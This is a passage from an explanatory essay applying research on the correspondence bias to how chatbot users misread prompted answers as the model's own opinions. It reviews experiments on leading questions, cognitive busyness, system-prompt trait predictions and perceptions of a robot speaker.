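The same women made both sets of recordings, so observers who allowed fully for the questions should have rated the two sets about equally on average. This makes their ratings harder to defend than the results of the classic essay studies, which Walker and colleagues consider consistent with unbiased reasoning. An answer to a leading question can reveal something about the speaker if she is unusually fluent or unusually reluctant. But each woman was equally extroverted on both recordings, so this can't justify a difference in the average ratings. The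 ratings would be defensible only if the observers honestly but wrongly expected shy people to have nothing to say about parties.

The observers who heard only the answers are the easiest to excuse, because they did not know what the interviewer had asked. They were like someone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with the prompt cropped out. A user who has just typed the prompt is more like the observers who heard everything.

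### How hearing the answers hid the bias

Swann and colleagues also asked the observers to rate whether the questions seemed biased, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The average was 5.24 among those who heard only the questions and 4.38 among those who also heard the answers. The second average was not significantly higher than that of the control group, who had not heard the questions.

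On another scale, the observers rated why the respondent had answered as she did, from 1 (because of the questions) to 7 (because of the kind of person she was). The average was 2.82 for those who heard only the questions and 4.52 for those who also heard the answers. So people could recognise a leading question when they heard it alone, but mostly stopped noticing once they also heard an answer. Part of the shift could be reasonable, because only the second group could hear how natural the answers sounded, but they sounded natural on both recordings of the same woman.

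The observers who heard only the questions said that the questions were biased and that any answers would mainly reflect the questions, yet they still rated the woman as the questions implied. Those who saw more bias tended to draw more extreme conclusions about her, with a correlation of 0.41. Swann and colleagues suspected that these observers took the bias as a sign that the interviewer already knew something about the woman.

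The second experiment tested this with 198 new observers and recordings from one pair of women. Swann and colleagues told half the observers that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl of question packages. They told the other half nothing about where the questions came from.

| What the observers heard | What they knew about the questions | Introvert questions | Extrovert questions | Difference |
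|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Nothing | 3.74 | 5.05 | 1.31 |
| Questions only | From a fishbowl | 4.12 | 4.10 | −0.02 |
| Answers only | Nothing | 3.63 | 4.81 | 1.18 |
| Answers only | From a fishbowl | 3.87 | 4.89 | 1.02 |
| Questions and answers | Nothing | 3.95 | 5.17 | 1.22 |
| Questions and answers | From a fishbowl | 3.81 | 4.76 | 0.95 |

Observers who believed that the questions had been picked at random from a fishbowl drew no conclusion from hearing the questions alone. When they could also hear the answers, the difference was still 0.95, compared with 1.22 for observers who knew nothing about the fishbowl. Of the 99 observers who heard about the fishbowl, 93 later said that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random, but they apparently did not realize that these random questions had also produced the answers.

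The explanation fits less well with the fact that 59 of the 99 observers who knew nothing about the fishbowl said the interviewer had known nothing about the respondent. If most of them really believed this, they can't have relied on her inside knowledge. However, only 29 of them thought the questions were random, so many may have vaguely sensed that the interviewer had some reason for asking.

The last two rows of the table matter most for a user. The tenant made up her question herself, so she has no reason to think that it reveals anything about the chatbot. She is in much the same position as an observer who knows about the fishbowl, but knowing about it did little to help observers who had also heard the answers. A friend who reads her conversation may make both mistakes. If she had asked "Why are you so hostile to tenants?", he might assume that the chatbot had done something earlier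 to justify the question.

People sometimes rely on an answer even when they know it is poor evidence. In *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* (1984), participants had to say how useful an essay written under constraint would be for judging its writer. Most said it was not useful, but then still attributed the essay's attitude to the writer.

### How often people accept the premise

The leading questions worked because the respondents went along with them. To see how general this is, Swann and colleagues reexamined 40 interviews from an earlier study, in which questioners had asked between 8 and 12 leading questions each. About half the time, the questions probed for a trait that the respondent did not have. Respondents accepted a question's premise 97% of the time, and it made little difference whether they had the trait.

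People sometimes rejected a question's premise. Swann and colleagues expected this when the premise concerned rare behaviour or clashed with how people saw themselves. One of the researchers had watched an interviewer ask a very introverted person how he or she livened things up at parties. The person replied, "I have never been to a party in my life." This refusal revealed far more about the person than going along would have, as it did with the Castro writers who balked at their orders.

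Answering can also change the person who answers, at least for a while. Swann and Craig Hill found that people who had answered introvert questions afterwards described themselves as more introverted than people who had answered extrovert questions did. The effect disappeared within several days. A listener who asked a follow-up question right after the interview would therefore have found apparent confirmation. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin similarly shifted after it wrote an essay about him, although the cause may be quite different.

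### Japanese and American participants

Nearly all the participants so far were American students, and some psychologists have argued that the correspondence bias depends on culture. They reason that people in East Asia pay more attention to the circumstances of an action, and so should discount it more as evidence of the person's attitude. In *Perceiver-induced constraint and attitude attribution in Japan and the US*, Masuda and Kitayama (2004) compared people in Japan and the US using constraints that the judges themselves imposed, and argued from the results that the bias does depend on culture.

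Two years earlier, Miyamoto and Kitayama had found that the cultural difference depended on how much the speaker's constrained behaviour revealed about their attitude. When it revealed something, Japanese and American participants showed an equally strong bias. When it revealed very little, the Americans still showed a strong bias and the Japanese showed none. A further study traced part of this difference to the explicit inferences participants made while forming their judgment.

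On these results, the Japanese participants came closer to the Bayesian standard. They inferred an attitude when the behaviour was informative and avoided doing so when it gave almost no information. The Americans' judgments hardly depended on how informative the behaviour was.

Jennings offers another explanation, in which both groups reason equally well from different starting assumptions. The model assumes that a writer under instruction produces a compromise between their own attitude and the position requested:

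expected position of the essay = a × (1 − s) + p × s

The model treats an essay's position as a weighted average of the writer's own attitude and the position requested. The weight on the request, s, is its strength, from 0 (no pressure) to 1 (irresistible). When 127 students judged essay writers from Miyamoto and Kitayama's materials, the model closely matched their average ratings with s at 0.75. At that strength, a quarter of the essay's position comes from the writer's own attitude, so the essay is still weak evidence of that attitude.

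How far a reader should move from the average depends on how much the reader expects attitudes to vary. In an invented example, attitudes follow a bell curve on a scale from −4 to +4, with an average of 0, and essays scatter around their expected position with a standard deviation of 1. Two writers each produce exactly the position requested, one at −3 and the other at +3. A reader who thinks that attitudes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2, should put the writers at −0.6 and +0.6. A reader who thinks that most people are close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 1, should put them at about −0.18 and +0.18. The second reader seems much less biased, although both have followed the same rule and allowed for the same amount of pressure.

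Jennings found that different starting assumptions could reproduce one of Miyamoto and Kitayama's results, but the choice of assumptions was speculative. Other comparisons of the two regions found no difference to explain. *Reexamination of the cultural differences in attribution process* (Toyama, 2023) tested Japanese and American adults online and found very similar patterns. Both groups showed the bias in the standard task, and in both it tended to disappear when the experiment made people notice the constraint. The two groups differed in their own attitudes to the topics, which fits the idea that people in different countries start from different assumptions.

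These studies make a large and general cultural difference doubtful. Jennings's point about starting assumptions applies to chatbots whatever explains the Japanese results. A user who believes that chatbots differ widely in their politics should infer more about a chatbot's politics from the same prompted answer than a user who believes they are all much alike, even if both judge the prompt's effect correctly.

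### How prompting a chatbot compares

None of these experiments exactly matches a conversation with a chatbot. In the studies by Gilbert and Jones and by Aronson and Jones, the judge shaped the other person's answers, whereas in those by Swann and colleagues the judge only listened while someone else shaped them.

| Set-up | Who chooses the content | How visible the control is | Whether the speaker could refuse |
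|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Jones | The judge picks one of two written answers | Plain, since the judge gives the signal | In principle, though the task is to read the answer aloud |
| Aronson and Jones | The solver, with clues from the judge | The judge knows the clues but not how much they helped | The solver could ignore a clue |
| Swann and colleagues | The interviewer picks the trait and the respondent picks the story | Audible in the questions, but easy to overlook after the answers | Yes, but people rarely do |
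| Prompting a chatbot | The user picks the topic and often the side, and the model picks the words | The latest message is on the screen, but the system prompt and saved memories usually are not | The model can decline or dispute the premise, as far as its training and system prompt allow |

In how the content was chosen, the tenant's prompt is closest to a leading question, since she set the direction and the model supplied the arguments. She could recreate Gilbert and Jones's experiment by telling the chatbot to reply only with "Rent control is a mistake." Few people would take that reply as the chatbot's opinion, but Gilbert and Jones's participants made a similar inference about a person.

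A chatbot's answers are less informative than those in the interviews because a language model has learned from text on every side of most public disputes and can argue fluently for positions it would rarely take by default. The women who answered Swann and colleagues' interviewers had to draw on their own lives, and someone who had never been to a party would have struggled. When asked to argue against a policy, the six models that Bruinsma and colleagues tested did so about as often as the interviewed students accepted a premise.

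The wording of an answer can make it seem more personal than it is. Kakuno and Ura (2008) found that Japanese participants drew stronger conclusions about the writer of an assigned essay when it contained the word "I", which Japanese writers can often leave out. A chatbot answer that begins with "I think" may have the same effect, and a user can prompt that phrase by asking "What do you think?"

Users may overlook how a prompt shaped an answer, even though the prompt usually stays on the screen above it and so seems more visible than the influence in any of the experiments. Swann and colleagues' observers had also heard the questions, but the answers still drew their attention away from them. Gilbert and Malone note that when a constraint works through a speaker's understanding, the judge has to consider the situation as the speaker sees it. A senator who praises abortion rights to a feminist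 audience reveals little about her own views, but she reveals a lot if she mistakenly believes she is addressing Catholic priests. A chatbot's equivalent of the speaker's view is its entire input, which the user rarely sees in full.

Gilbert and Malone distinguish constraints that remove a person's options from constraints that only make some options more attractive. A quiz contestant who doesn't know an answer can't give it, however much he wants to. A student whose debate coach tells him to defend Castro could still refuse and attack Castro, though this would annoy the coach. A prompt is more like the coach's instruction, because the model could produce a different answer, and some models do so more often than others.

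Gilbert and Malone also describe cases in which discounting is a mistake because people choose their own situations. Bankers dress conservatively because the job demands it, but conservative people are also more likely to become bankers, so an observer who discounts their dress because of the job will underestimate how conservative they are. This argument does not apply to the tenant, because the chatbot did not choose her question. It would apply in part if she had picked this chatbot for its reputation for opposing regulation, but her evidence would then be the reputation, which she knew before she typed anything.

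## Why people fail to allow for their own prompt

The tenant decided that the chatbot was against rent control a minute after she typed the instruction that made it argue that way. She knew enough to discount the answer but still took it as the chatbot's opinion. Gilbert and Malone divide a judgment like hers into steps, each of which can fail in its own way. They think psychologists disagreed for so long about the cause of the correspondence bias because different researchers were often studying different failures.

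Their running example is a hostage who makes anti-American remarks while a terrorist threatens him. An observer has to notice the threat and know that most people would say anything to stay alive. She then hears the remarks and compares them with what she expected. If they are no stronger than she expected, she has no reason to think the hostage sympathises with his captors. In a revised version of the sequence, observers infer the sympathy as soon as they hear the remarks, and have to correct that inference when they notice that the remarks are what they would expect under the threat.

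The tenant's judgment goes through the same steps:

| Step | What she should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive the situation | Notice that her prompt, and perhaps hidden instructions, asked for one side | Lack of awareness: she misses or forgets part of the input |
| Form an expectation | Expect almost any chatbot to argue that side when asked | Unrealistic expectation: she thinks a neutral chatbot would have objected |
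| Perceive the behaviour | Read the answer as no more hostile to rent control than it is | Inflated categorization: she finds extra hostility because she was expecting some |
| Infer a disposition | Treat "it opposes rent control" as a first guess | The guess comes quickly and with little effort |
| Correct the inference | Drop the guess, because the answer matches the expectation | Incomplete correction: her mind is on something else and the guess stands |

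An early error leads to errors in the later steps. If the tenant wrongly believes that a neutral chatbot would have objected, she will correct her first guess too little, however careful she is.

### Causes that the judge can't see

Gilbert and Malone illustrate lack of awareness with the quizmaster experiment. Contestants and observers rated the student who wrote the questions as more knowledgeable than the student who had to answer them. But the questioner had shown ten things they knew and none that they didn't, so a fair comparison would have let the contestant write ten questions too.

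The observers may have noticed this advantage and only slightly misjudged its size. In *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, Walker, Christenfeld and Vul argue from five studies that observers do allow for the two roles and estimate the advantage with surprising accuracy. The effect also depends on the details of the game. In *The Correspondence Bias: A Robust Phenomenon?*, Russell (1992) had 100 students judge a quiz and found no bias when the questioner used ready-made questions and the contestant answered six of them correctly.

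A user who writes a prompt is in the same position as the questioner in a quiz, and questioners seem to avoid the error. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) reports that contestants overrate the questioner's cleverness but questioners do not. Perhaps setting the task makes a person more aware of its effect. However, the questioners were rating themselves, and the 1996 study proposes that the whole pattern may come from a norm of modesty, which leads people to praise others but not themselves. Modesty could not have affected Gilbert and Jones's experiment, because participants judged someone else's politics, and they still made the error even though they had chosen that person's answers.

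People can't allow for the effect of an instruction they don't know about. In a chat, the user usually can't see the system prompt and may have forgotten what the app has saved about her. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test, a user with stored opinions on guns and abortion got suggestions about border barriers, and nothing in such an answer shows that the stored opinions caused it. The quiz does not show, however, that users overlook these inputs.

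A user can still allow for the possibility that a hidden instruction or saved detail shaped the answer. In the tenant's example, the invented figures gave an 80% chance that a model that opposes rent control would answer her neutral question against it, and a 20% chance that any other model would. An answer against rent control therefore raised her estimate that the model opposes it from 50% to 80%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance, again invented, that a hidden instruction or saved detail would make any model answer against rent control. The two probabilities become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Their ratio is about 1.95, so her estimate should rise only to 66%.

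A user may know every word of her prompt and still misjudge how a chatbot that has only those words will interpret it. Gilbert and Malone describe an experiment by Keysar in which Linda, who disliked a restaurant that Ely had recommended, left him a note calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Participants who knew her real opinion read the note as sarcastic and thought Ely would too, although he didn't know she had disliked the meal.

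The tenant may have meant to ask whether rent control harms tenants, perhaps because a neighbour had told her it does. But her prompt only asked the model to explain why it does. If she assumes the model understood that she wanted its honest view, she will read the four paragraphs as that view. This is an inference from Keysar's result, and a test would have to ask users how they thought the model had interpreted their question.

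### Forgetting who contributed what

In a long conversation, the user may also lose track of which points she introduced. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote one sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini.

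About six days later, Zindulka and colleagues showed participants their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had not written. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with the AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
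|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had put an AI idea into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as theirs. When the AI had worded one of their ideas, they credited the idea to the AI 36% of the time. They seem to have judged where an idea came from partly by its wording, which was all they saw in the second session. More than half mentioned writing style as a clue.

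The tenant's conversation is closest to the third row, because she supplied the claim that rent control harms tenants and the chatbot turned it into paragraphs. In the experiment, half of the AI-worded sentences expressed the participant's own idea. The figures therefore imply that when participants credited the idea in an AI-worded sentence to the AI, they were wrong roughly a third of the time.

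Participants' confidence did little to help them spot these mistakes. When the AI had worded their own ideas, they rated their certainty at about 80 out of 100, and they were hardly more certain when right than when wrong. A statistical model of the answers estimated that participants remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences. They guessed the rest, and when they guessed about a sentence, they tended to credit the AI.

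Zindulka and colleagues did not ask what the chatbot believed. Someone can credit an idea to an AI without thinking that the AI holds it as an opinion, so the experiment tests only the first half of the mistake, crediting the idea to the wrong source. The participants also had no record to consult, whereas the tenant could see her prompt when she made her judgment. They are more like the tenant a week later, when she tells a friend that "the chatbot pointed out" something she had typed herself, although she can still check if she has kept the conversation.

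### Expecting too little of a prompt

People can see a constraint and still misjudge how strong it is. Gilbert and Malone suggest that observers often estimate what anyone would do by imagining what they would do themselves. In one experiment they cite, students decided whether to walk around wearing a signboard that read "Eat at Joe's". Both those who agreed and those who refused thought their choice was typical, and they drew conclusions about the character of people who chose differently.

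People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. In 1980, Sherman asked students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it, and nearly three quarters predicted they would not. According to Gilbert and Malone, compliance with such requests is usually very high, though Walker, Smith and Vul cite a study in which only about two thirds complied.

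Suppose the tenant uses herself as a guide and expects a chatbot that doesn't oppose rent control to write the case against it only 25% of the time. She still expects one that does oppose it to comply 98% of the time. Her likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.25, or about 3.9, and her estimate rises from 50% to 80%. Her reasoning is valid, but her 25% figure is far too low. The six models that Bruinsma and colleagues tested argued against a proposal in at least 97% of answers when the prompt called it a bad idea. If she had used a realistic figure like that, her estimate would have hardly moved.

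The same false premise would lead her to underestimate how much a refusal reveals about a chatbot. Gilbert and Malone make this point about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone else severe electric shocks. Observers expect most people to refuse, so they see nothing remarkable in the few who did. If the tenant thinks most chatbots would object to a one-sided request, she will see nothing unusual in one that does, even though its objection sets it apart from most others.

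It's harder to say how common such errors are. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists choose situations whose power will surprise people, so their experiments can't show how often people underestimate the power of situations in ordinary life. People sometimes overestimate it. In a 1958 experiment by Strickland, supervisors attributed too much of an employee's honest work to their own monitoring, and so underestimated how honest the employee was. A user who has worked hard on a prompt could similarly attribute too much of the chatbot's answer to it.

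### Predicting what a system prompt will do

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 American adults each write a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support through difficult times. Before chatting with it, participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10, each running between two opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest.

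Karny and colleagues compared these predictions with measurements taken inside the model, a small one called Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each scale, they had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, for example to show compassion or to be detached. They recorded its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the other gave a direction, b, that stands for the trait. They then took the activations at the last token of the participant's system prompt, a, and computed how far these pointed along b:

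score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The researchers rescaled the scores using system prompts that another model had written to express each trait as strongly as possible, and split every scale into its two opposite traits. Toxicity, one of the 16 traits, never showed up in the scores. Participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15. The numbers in brackets give the average error in standard deviations.

| Participants' predictions | Traits |
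|---|---|
| Too high | Encouraging (1.19), casual (1.06), honest (1.06), funny (1.04), factual (0.98), empathetic (0.74), antisocial (0.23) |
| Too low | Serious (1.82), sycophantic (0.42), formal (0.35), respectful (a small error) |
| No significant error | Social, unempathetic, discouraging, hallucinatory |

So participants mostly overestimated how much their prompts would bring out the traits they wanted, and underestimated how much sycophancy they would produce. Both errors could lead someone to misjudge the model. A user who asks for a supportive companion and doesn't expect flattery may decide the model is naturally flattering, when her instruction brought out much of the flattery. If she expects great warmth and gets a moderate amount, she may decide the model is cold, when her instruction was just weaker than she thought. The study did not test whether people make these judgments,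 because Karny and colleagues asked participants only for predictions.

The count of 11 errors includes three mistakes twice. Expecting too much honesty and too little sycophancy is one mistake on one scale, and the same goes for funny and serious, and for casual and formal. That leaves eight errors, one on each scale. The size of the errors is also uncertain, because a rating of 8 out of 10 for empathy has no natural equivalent in a model's activations. If the most extreme prompts score very high, an ordinary warm prompt will score low by comparison, and a sensible prediction for it will look too high. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their rating scale may have exaggerated the errors.

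The scores describe the model's state after it has read the system prompt, which may not match how it behaves over a ten-minute conversation. They followed the strength of the instructions closely for empathy and humour, moderately for sycophancy and weakly for hallucination. Participants' predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. It is less certain that they could predict how much more.

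Karny and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing about half the participants a circular chart of their chatbot's predicted traits before they began chatting. These participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but they revised their prompts no more often than the others did, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The researchers did not ask participants to predict the traits again, so they could not tell whether the chart had made anyone's predictions more accurate.

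Afterwards, participants who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who didn't (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7). But the change in trust since the start did not differ significantly between the two groups, so this is weak evidence that the chart was responsible. One participant who had seen the chart learned how strong the prompt was by editing it, and wrote that a new prompt "completely changed the character more than I anticipated".

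### Credit for better results

Users also have to judge how much credit the model deserves for a good result. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with 1,893 people who tried to recreate a target image by describing it to an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the more advanced DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Each made at least ten attempts, and the generator kept no memory of earlier ones, so any improvement between attempts had to come from the prompt or luck.

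People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, by 0.0164 on a measure of image similarity. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two influences, Jahani and colleagues later ran the prompts again on both generators and compared the results with those of DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

| Prompts written by | Run on | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
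| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not statistically significant) |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the total gain to the better model itself and the rest to users adapting their prompts to what the model could do. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* that "people often assume that better results come mostly from better models". The experiment did not test whether people assume this, because nobody asked the participants whether they credited the model or their prompts.

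The even split also depends on the order of the comparison. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first and the prompts second. If the prompts change first, while the model is still DALL-E 2, they add only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the switch to DALL-E 3 adds the other 88%. The longer prompts helped little until a model could follow them. A user who gets better answers after moving to a new chatbot would be wrong to give the model all the credit, but no single percentage is the correct share for the prompts.

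A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts, often adding details they had not asked for. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. (MIT Sloan describes it as a 58% drop in performance, which would be a much larger effect.) Participants had no way of knowing that the rewriting caused part of the problem. They could reasonably have concluded that the image generator was bad at following instructions, which was true of the service as a whole but not of the image model.

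### Reading the answer through the prompt

The errors so far come from knowing too little about the situation. Knowing about it can also cause errors, because it creates expectations that affect how people perceive ambiguous behaviour. Gilbert and Malone take this idea from the psychologist Yaacov Trope and illustrate it most clearly with a 1976 experiment by Snyder and Frankel.

Snyder and Frankel showed participants a silent film of a young woman being interviewed. They told some that the interviewer was asking about politics and others that he was asking about sex, a more embarrassing topic. Participants who learned the topic after the film allowed for it, judging the woman to be a less anxious person if they thought the topic was sex, since anyone might fidget at such questions. Those who learned the topic before the film judged her to be a more anxious person if they thought it was sex,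 because they expected her to be nervous and so saw more nervousness in the same film.

Both groups could have been subtracting the right amount for the topic. Suppose the woman showed 3 units of anxiety and the topic was enough to cause all 3. An observer who sees 3 units and subtracts 3 will attribute none of the anxiety to her character. An observer who expects anxiety, and so sees 4 units, will also subtract 3 but attribute the remaining unit to her character. To judge her accurately, an observer would need to assess her behaviour without being influenced by knowing the topic.

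A chatbot user always knows the topic before she reads the reply, because she has just typed it. If the tenant's leading prompt gets the reply "Rent control protects sitting tenants, though it can reduce the supply of flats", she may read it as a case against rent control with a polite opening. Someone who had asked why rent control helps tenants could read the same sentence as a defence of it. Even if both correctly allow for the prompt's effect on the reply, each will still attribute some attitude to the chatbot.

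This argument relies on a limited analogy with the film. The effect needs ambiguity, and four paragraphs that openly attack rent control are too clear for a reader to see much more hostility than is there. Expectations can also have the opposite effect. Gilbert and Malone imagine a churchgoer who expects a sermon on Christian morals and hears a lecture in praise of bisexuality, which may seem to him even more liberal than it is. Similarly, a balanced answer to the tenant's prompt might seem to her like a defence of rent control.

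Snyder and Frankel's design would be easy to repeat with chatbots. Researchers could show two groups the same hedged answer, with one group seeing the prompt before the answer and the other seeing it afterward, and ask both what the chatbot thinks. If a leading prompt moves the two groups' judgments in opposite directions, the prompt is changing how people read the answer.

### Correcting a first impression while busy

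The last step takes effort, and people may not have the attention to spare. In *On Cognitive Busyness* (Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, 1988), 47 students watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger. She looked anxious in five of them. For some students, the subtitles on those five gave unsettling topics, such as her sexual fantasies. For the others, all the topics were harmless, such as world travel. Half of each group also had to memorise the topics while they watched.

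The students then rated how anxious the woman was as a person, on a scale from 1 to 13.

| Subtitles | Only watched | Watched and memorised the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topics | 10.31 | 9.28 |
| Unsettling topics | 7.79 | 8.88 |
| Difference | 2.52 | 0.40 |

Students who only watched judged the woman to be less anxious by nature when the topics could explain her nerves. Those who memorised the topics made almost no such allowance because they lacked the spare attention, even though they later recalled more of the topics than the others did. Among the memorisers who had seen the unsettling topics, those who remembered the most also tended to rate the woman as the most anxious.

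The second experiment is closer to a chat. Students listened to a man reading a speech for or against legal abortion, after learning that the experimenter had assigned him the side. Some also knew that they would have to write and read a speech of their own afterwards. The students rated the speaker's own attitude on a 13-point scale, where higher meant more in favour of legal abortion. Those who only had to listen rated the speaker for legal abortion at 8.7 and the speaker against it at 5.4, a gap of 3.3. Those expecting to write a speech rated them at 10.6 and 4.2, a gap of 6.4. This time a larger gap means a weaker correction, because students who allowed properly for the assigned side would have rated the two speakers similarly.

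The students who expected to write a speech should have found it easy to sympathise with a speaker who had no choice of side, since they were about to be in the same position. They remembered his assignment as well as the other students did and were just as sure of their judgments. Gilbert and colleagues compare them to people in conversation, who often rehearse their reply while the other person is talking.

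A chatbot user does something similar when she reads an answer while planning her next message. The tenant might be thinking about whether to ask for sources, or how to shorten the argument, and never consider what her prompt had contributed. She would still remember the prompt, but remembering alone did not help the students.

But a chat is less demanding than the experiments were. Participants couldn't control the pace of the clips or the speech, whereas the tenant can reread the answer and take an hour to reply. She doesn't have to look interested or worry about what the chatbot thinks of her. The students also knew they would have to read a speech into a microphone, which is more distracting than a follow-up question. A user on a phone with another task open may be about as busy as they were, though.

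Composing the next message could plausibly act as a cognitive load, but the experiments with students do not establish that it does. A direct test would show people a chatbot's answer to their own one-sided prompt and tell half of them that they must send a follow-up. Everyone would rate the chatbot's attitude before anyone typed a follow-up. If composing makes it harder to allow for the prompt, ratings after "for" and "against" prompts should differ more among those preparing a message. Letting everyone read for as long as they liked would show whether the effect persists when users set their own pace.

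Practice may reduce the problem. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people in a familiar setting can learn to correct for the situation automatically, so someone who has used chatbots every day for years might allow for a leading prompt without thinking about it. They also warn against exaggerating the bias. Nearly all undistracted observers make some allowance for the situation, and their usual error is to make slightly too little.

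There is little evidence that users read attitudes into an answer simply because it takes up more of the screen than their prompt. Many psychologists have argued that people attribute behaviour to whatever catches their attention, but Gilbert and Malone reviewed the four studies usually cited for this and found little support. In the best known, by Taylor and Fiske, observers sat facing one of two people in a conversation. They thought that person had more influence on the conversation, but did not see his behaviour as a better guide to his character. On this evidence, a long answer matters only if it leads the user to overlook her prompt or keeps her from using what she knows about it.

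What the user wants to find out matters too. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1993 study by Krull in which some observers of an anxious woman were trying to learn about her topic of conversation rather than her personality. They first inferred that the topic must be very upsetting, then had to correct for the possibility that she was an anxious person. Under mental load they failed to make that correction and attributed too much of her anxiety to the topic. The tenant may have asked her question to learn about rent control rather than about the chatbot's politics. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, she would conclude too much about rent control when she was busy, because her own prompt had made the answer one-sided.

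## How over-attribution is measured in people's judgments of machines

To find out whether the tenant read too much into her chatbot's answer, a psychologist would need a record of what she thinks the chatbot is like and a standard to compare it with. Jones and Harris had readers rate each writer's attitude on a numerical scale. As the standard, they compared the ratings of writers whom an instructor had assigned to opposite sides. The closest study of machines used the same method with a robot in place of the writer.

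### A robot that argued against medical marijuana

Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed American adults a one-minute video of a speech about legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed to deliver the same words at a similar speed and with similar gestures. The speech either supported legalisation, as about nine in ten Americans did, or opposed it. The two versions differed only in phrases such as "should" and "should not". The researchers told participants either that the speaker had chosen the position or that it had been assigned.

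The analysis included 231 participants in eight groups of roughly 29. They rated what the speaker "truly believes" from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). Edwards and Edwards had excluded people who opposed legalisation, so that the speech against it would be unpopular with all participants.

| Speaker | Position | Speech for | Speech against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
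| Human | Assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | Chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot | Assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

If participants had allowed for the assignment, the differences in the "assigned" rows would have been clearly smaller than those in the "chosen" rows. A test covering both speakers found no reliable sign of this (p = 0.36). In the first Castro experiment, knowing about the assignment had cut the difference in half. Here it shrank by about a third for the human and by 4% for the robot. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest allowance for the human speaker.

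Participants drew stronger conclusions from the side a speech took when the speaker was a robot than when it was a human. Edwards and Edwards measured this with partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. For the side of the speech, it was 0.21 for the human and 0.58 for the robot. Nearly all of the difference came from the speech against legalisation, after which participants rated the human 3.89 on average and the robot 2.56.

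Different starting estimates for humans and robots could justify some of this. Suppose participants think an opponent of legalisation is four times as likely as a supporter to give the speech against it. They know that only about 9% of Americans are opponents, so the speech should raise their estimate that the human speaker is one to about 28%. They have no such figure for robots, and if they start at 50%, the same speech should take them to 80%. The same reasoning implies that participants should have been surer of the human's support than of the robot's after the speech in favour, but they rated the two about equally. A likelihood ratio of four is also far too high for a speech that someone else assigned.

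Participants were more confident in their judgments of the robot (4.95 out of 7) than of the human (4.42). Their confidence did not reliably depend on whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it, although anyone who thought an assigned speech was uninformative should have been less confident when judging one.

On eight scales such as likeable and trustworthy, participants gave the robot an average of 3.91 when it had chosen to argue against legalisation and 4.71 when it had been told to. So they considered the assignment when deciding how much they liked the robot but ignored it when deciding what it believed. For the human speaker, the assignment made no reliable difference to either judgment. Some participants may have missed the assignment, because the attention check asked only which side the speaker had taken, but the difference in the robot's ratings makes this unlikely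 to fully explain their judgments of its beliefs.

### What people may mean by a robot's attitude

Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call their result an error. People judging a speaker who was assigned a position never learn what the speaker really thinks, so their guess could be right. A rating that agrees with the speech also does not prove that the judge underestimated the situation's influence. With robots, there is the further problem that a programmed machine presumably has no private opinion that could differ from its words. Someone who understands this may say that Pepper opposes legalisation and mean only that Pepper argues against it.

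On this reading, participants gave the programming so much weight that they treated it as the robot's attitude. Their ratings would then look like those of people who gave the programming no weight. But people who are only describing the speech should expect Pepper to argue the other side as soon as someone assigns it, while people who credit Pepper with an attitude should expect some opposition to remain. Edwards and Edwards did not ask participants to predict another speech, so their study can't distinguish the two groups.

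The study also differs from the tenant's situation. Its participants watched a recording of a scripted robot and did not prompt it, so they had no part in choosing which side it argued and could not ask for the opposite speech. The study could not compare their ratings with a true attitude, whereas researchers could measure a language model's default stance.

### Insults that a programmer had written

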